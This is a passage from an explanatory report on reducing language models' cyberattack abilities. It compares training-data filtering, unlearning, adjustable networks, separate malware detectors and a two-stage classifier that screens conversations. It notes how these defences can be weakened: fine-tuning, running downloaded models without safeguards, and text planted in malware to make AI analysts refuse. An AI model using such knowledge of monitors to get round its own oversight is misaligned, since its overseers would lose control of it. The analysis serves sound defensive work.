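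A developer who aims for 25% on this test would therefore be trying to remove basic computing knowledge. Easley and Farquhar worked out a better target for Gemma 2 9B, which initially answered 58% of the questions correctly. An ideal model would guess on the 108 dangerous questions and keep its knowledge of the 20 harmless ones. If it answered 58% of the harmless ones correctly, it would score (0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128, or about 30%. If it answered all of them correctly, as it probably should since they are easy, it would score about 37%.

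Their own method brought the model down to 37%, with almost no loss on ordinary computing questions. It retrains a finished model and involves no filtering. A classifier examines the numbers inside the model as it reads a question and estimates whether the question calls for forbidden knowledge. The training changes the model's middle layers until the classifier can no longer tell, then fits the classifier again and repeats. By the end, the model's internal representations of dangerous and ordinary computing questions were almost indistinguishable.

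Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still separate medical text from other text, even though they knew little medicine. Easley and Farquhar's method works by erasing that kind of separation. If the model's later layers receive nearly the same representation for hacking questions as for other questions, the model has little basis for deciding whether a request is about hacking. The method suppresses the answers, but it may also remove the coarse recognition that a filter leaves in place, which is a drawback for defenders.

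Easley and Farquhar do not guarantee that the method removes the knowledge, since the model might only be unable to express it, and they say it does not stop an attacker who can fine-tune the model. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in three families of unlearning methods, which try to remove knowledge from a trained model by adjusting its internal numbers. None achieved what they call true forgetting, which would make the model equivalent to one retrained without the unwanted material.

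By that definition, a model whose developers filtered the material perfectly from the start has nothing to forget, so filtering is in this respect the strongest way to remove exposure. But even that model could still build offensive ability from general programming skill, and the definition does not count this as a failure. Shankar and colleagues argue that dangerous knowledge, including attack techniques, calls for true forgetting as a minimum defense, but this minimum may not be enough for cyberattacks.

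In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) asked why cyber knowledge is harder to suppress than other dangerous knowledge. They adapted a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, so that its operator can turn down parts of the network for some users and not others. They then searched for settings that would lower the model's accuracy on the biology, chemistry and cyber parts of the WMDP benchmark without harming its other abilities. On questions they had not used in the search, the best biology setting lowered accuracy by 3.8 percentage points and the best chemistry setting by 5.3, but the best cyber setting did not lower it.

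To find out why, Vanagas and colleagues turned down 84 parts of the network one at a time, at nine strengths each, and kept the 586 results that did little damage to the model's general language ability. They measured how much each change reduced the model's preference for the correct answer. On average, a strong change had only 36% as much effect on cyber questions as on biology and chemistry questions.

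This might mean that cyber knowledge is hard to separate from general skill, but the full model also had less cyber knowledge to lose. It answered 43.2% of the cyber questions correctly, compared with 67.6% for biology and 53.4% for chemistry. When Vanagas and colleagues compared matched sets of 87 questions per subject that the model had answered correctly, they no longer found a clear difference between cyber and biology. Chemistry remained easier to suppress than either.

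Vanagas and colleagues also checked whether changes that worsened the model's performance on cyber questions tended to worsen it on seven ordinary academic subjects. This happened no more for cyber than for biology and chemistry. The seven subjects include college computer science but not programming. The researchers say the direct test would be to check whether suppressing cyber knowledge damages a model's coding, which they had not done.

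This is weak evidence that cyber knowledge can be separated from general knowledge, and it comes from a very small model. It is also little evidence about ability, because answering a question about an exploit technique is much easier than building an exploit and doesn't require judging whether a particular program is malicious. A filter could lower a model's WMDP-Cyber score by 20 points and barely change its ability to produce or recognize attacks, or it could damage one ability far more than the other.

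### Measuring recognition and production separately

None of the evidence so far comes from an experiment that filtered out material about cyberattacks and then measured recognition and production separately. Such an experiment would train four models of the same size on the same amount of text. One would train on unfiltered text, one on text without working attack code, and one on text without anything about security. The fourth would train on text with a random selection of programming text removed, to show how much of any loss in ability came from having less code to learn from.

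In the recognition test, researchers would measure each model's ROC AUC on programs that first appeared after the training data ended, half of them malicious. They would run the test once without help and again after giving every model the same labeled samples. The second result matters more to an antivirus company, which has its own samples. The production test would resemble the OSS-Fuzz test and run on isolated computers, once with access to reference documents and once without.

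If the model trained without attack code lost much of its production score but little of its recognition score, developers would have a filter that separates the two abilities. If the model trained without any security text lost more recognition than production, a broad filter would be worse for defenders than no filter. If a filtered model's production score dropped slightly when it had no reference documents but did not drop when it had them, the filter would protect only against models that cannot look things up.

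Cost is the main obstacle to testing this. Rathi and Radford could study medical filtering with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters because even small models learn some medicine. Small models cannot build exploits, so a filter would have no such ability to remove. On ExploitBench, Claude Sonnet 5, a recent and capable model, produced no complete exploits, and Opus 4.8 produced two. The experiment might require training several models about as strong as Opus 4.8 from scratch.

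Finer scoring would make a filter's effect easier to measure. ExploitBench divides the path from a first crash to full control into 16 steps and counts how many a model completes. Sonnet 5 averaged 4.18 steps per attempt and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56, with a prompt to keep trying whenever they stopped early. For a model at that level, a filter's effect would show in the average long before the model could complete an attack.

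### Keeping attack samples in a separate detector

Developers may be able to avoid some of this trade-off by using malware classifiers. They could filter attack code out of a general language model's training text and use the malicious files to train a separate detector that only returns a score. When a user asked about a suspicious file, the language model would send it to the detector. If the detector returned a 0.95 probability that the file was malicious, the language model could recommend blocking it without having trained on malware.

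The arrangement confines most of the exposure to a program that cannot write anything. It may also detect malware better than a general model alone, as boosted trees did in the comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Retraining the detector as malware changes takes much less computation than retraining a language model. A plain classifier also cannot refuse to examine a file, so it isn't stopped by the text that malware authors hide in files to make AI analysts refuse.

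Most of the limits arise because a classifier's score contains little information. The language model would still have to explain what the file does, and EMBER2024's classifiers for specific behaviors performed too poorly to do this instead. Gemini wrote good detection rules, but as far as Saul and colleagues report, its developers had not filtered out its knowledge of attacks. A filtered model might write worse rules. Developers could reduce the problem by removing only working malware code from the training text and keeping written analyses.

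The detector also would not reduce the language model's general skill. Judging by Opus 5, a filtered model that programs well enough could still find flaws and build some exploits. Developers would need another safeguard to address that.

AI companies already use separate classifiers to detect cyber misuse, though these judge conversations rather than files. Anthropic screens every Opus 5 conversation in two stages. A probe first checks the model's internal activations for signs of a cyber request, then passes suspicious conversations to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block them. Anthropic trained this second model on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks that its own automated testers generated. Opus 5 keeps its abilities, and the safeguards restrict who can use them.

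Safeguards may greatly limit the attacks the public can carry out with a model. Claude Fable 5.1 is the public version of Mythos 5.1, and on most of its interfaces, flagged requests go to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that the safeguards triggered consistently in all its cyber capability tests, so Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on them. Opus 4.8 built a working exploit in 8.8% of the Firefox trials, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5, and Mythos 5.1 is at least as strong as Mythos 5. According to the card, getting around the safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible.

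A classifier of this kind can also separate uses that are hard to separate by filtering training data. Opus 5 lets everyone look for flaws in source code, which software developers usually have for their own programs. It blocks the same search in compiled programs, where Anthropic considers attackers the more common users. Both tasks need much the same knowledge, so removing text about one would also make the model worse at the other.

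Access can also differ between users. Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to have some of the blocks lifted for their work. Filtering changes the one model that everyone uses, so it withholds the same knowledge from attackers and verified defenders. Vanagas and colleagues designed their adjustable network to avoid this problem within a single model.

The probe in the two-stage safeguard can only detect cyber requests if the main model represents them differently from other requests. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that a filtered model would still do so, at least for the broad distinction between security requests and others. A model retrained with Easley and Farquhar's method might not, and its developers would then have to rely on the second stage alone.

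Users can run a model that anyone can download without its external safeguards, so filtering is one of the few protections that stay with the model. A separate malware detector would let users recover some of the lost ability to recognize malware without giving them back the attack code.

That division of labor works much less well for finding new flaws, because confirming a flaw often requires building an input that triggers it, which a detector that only returns a score cannot do.
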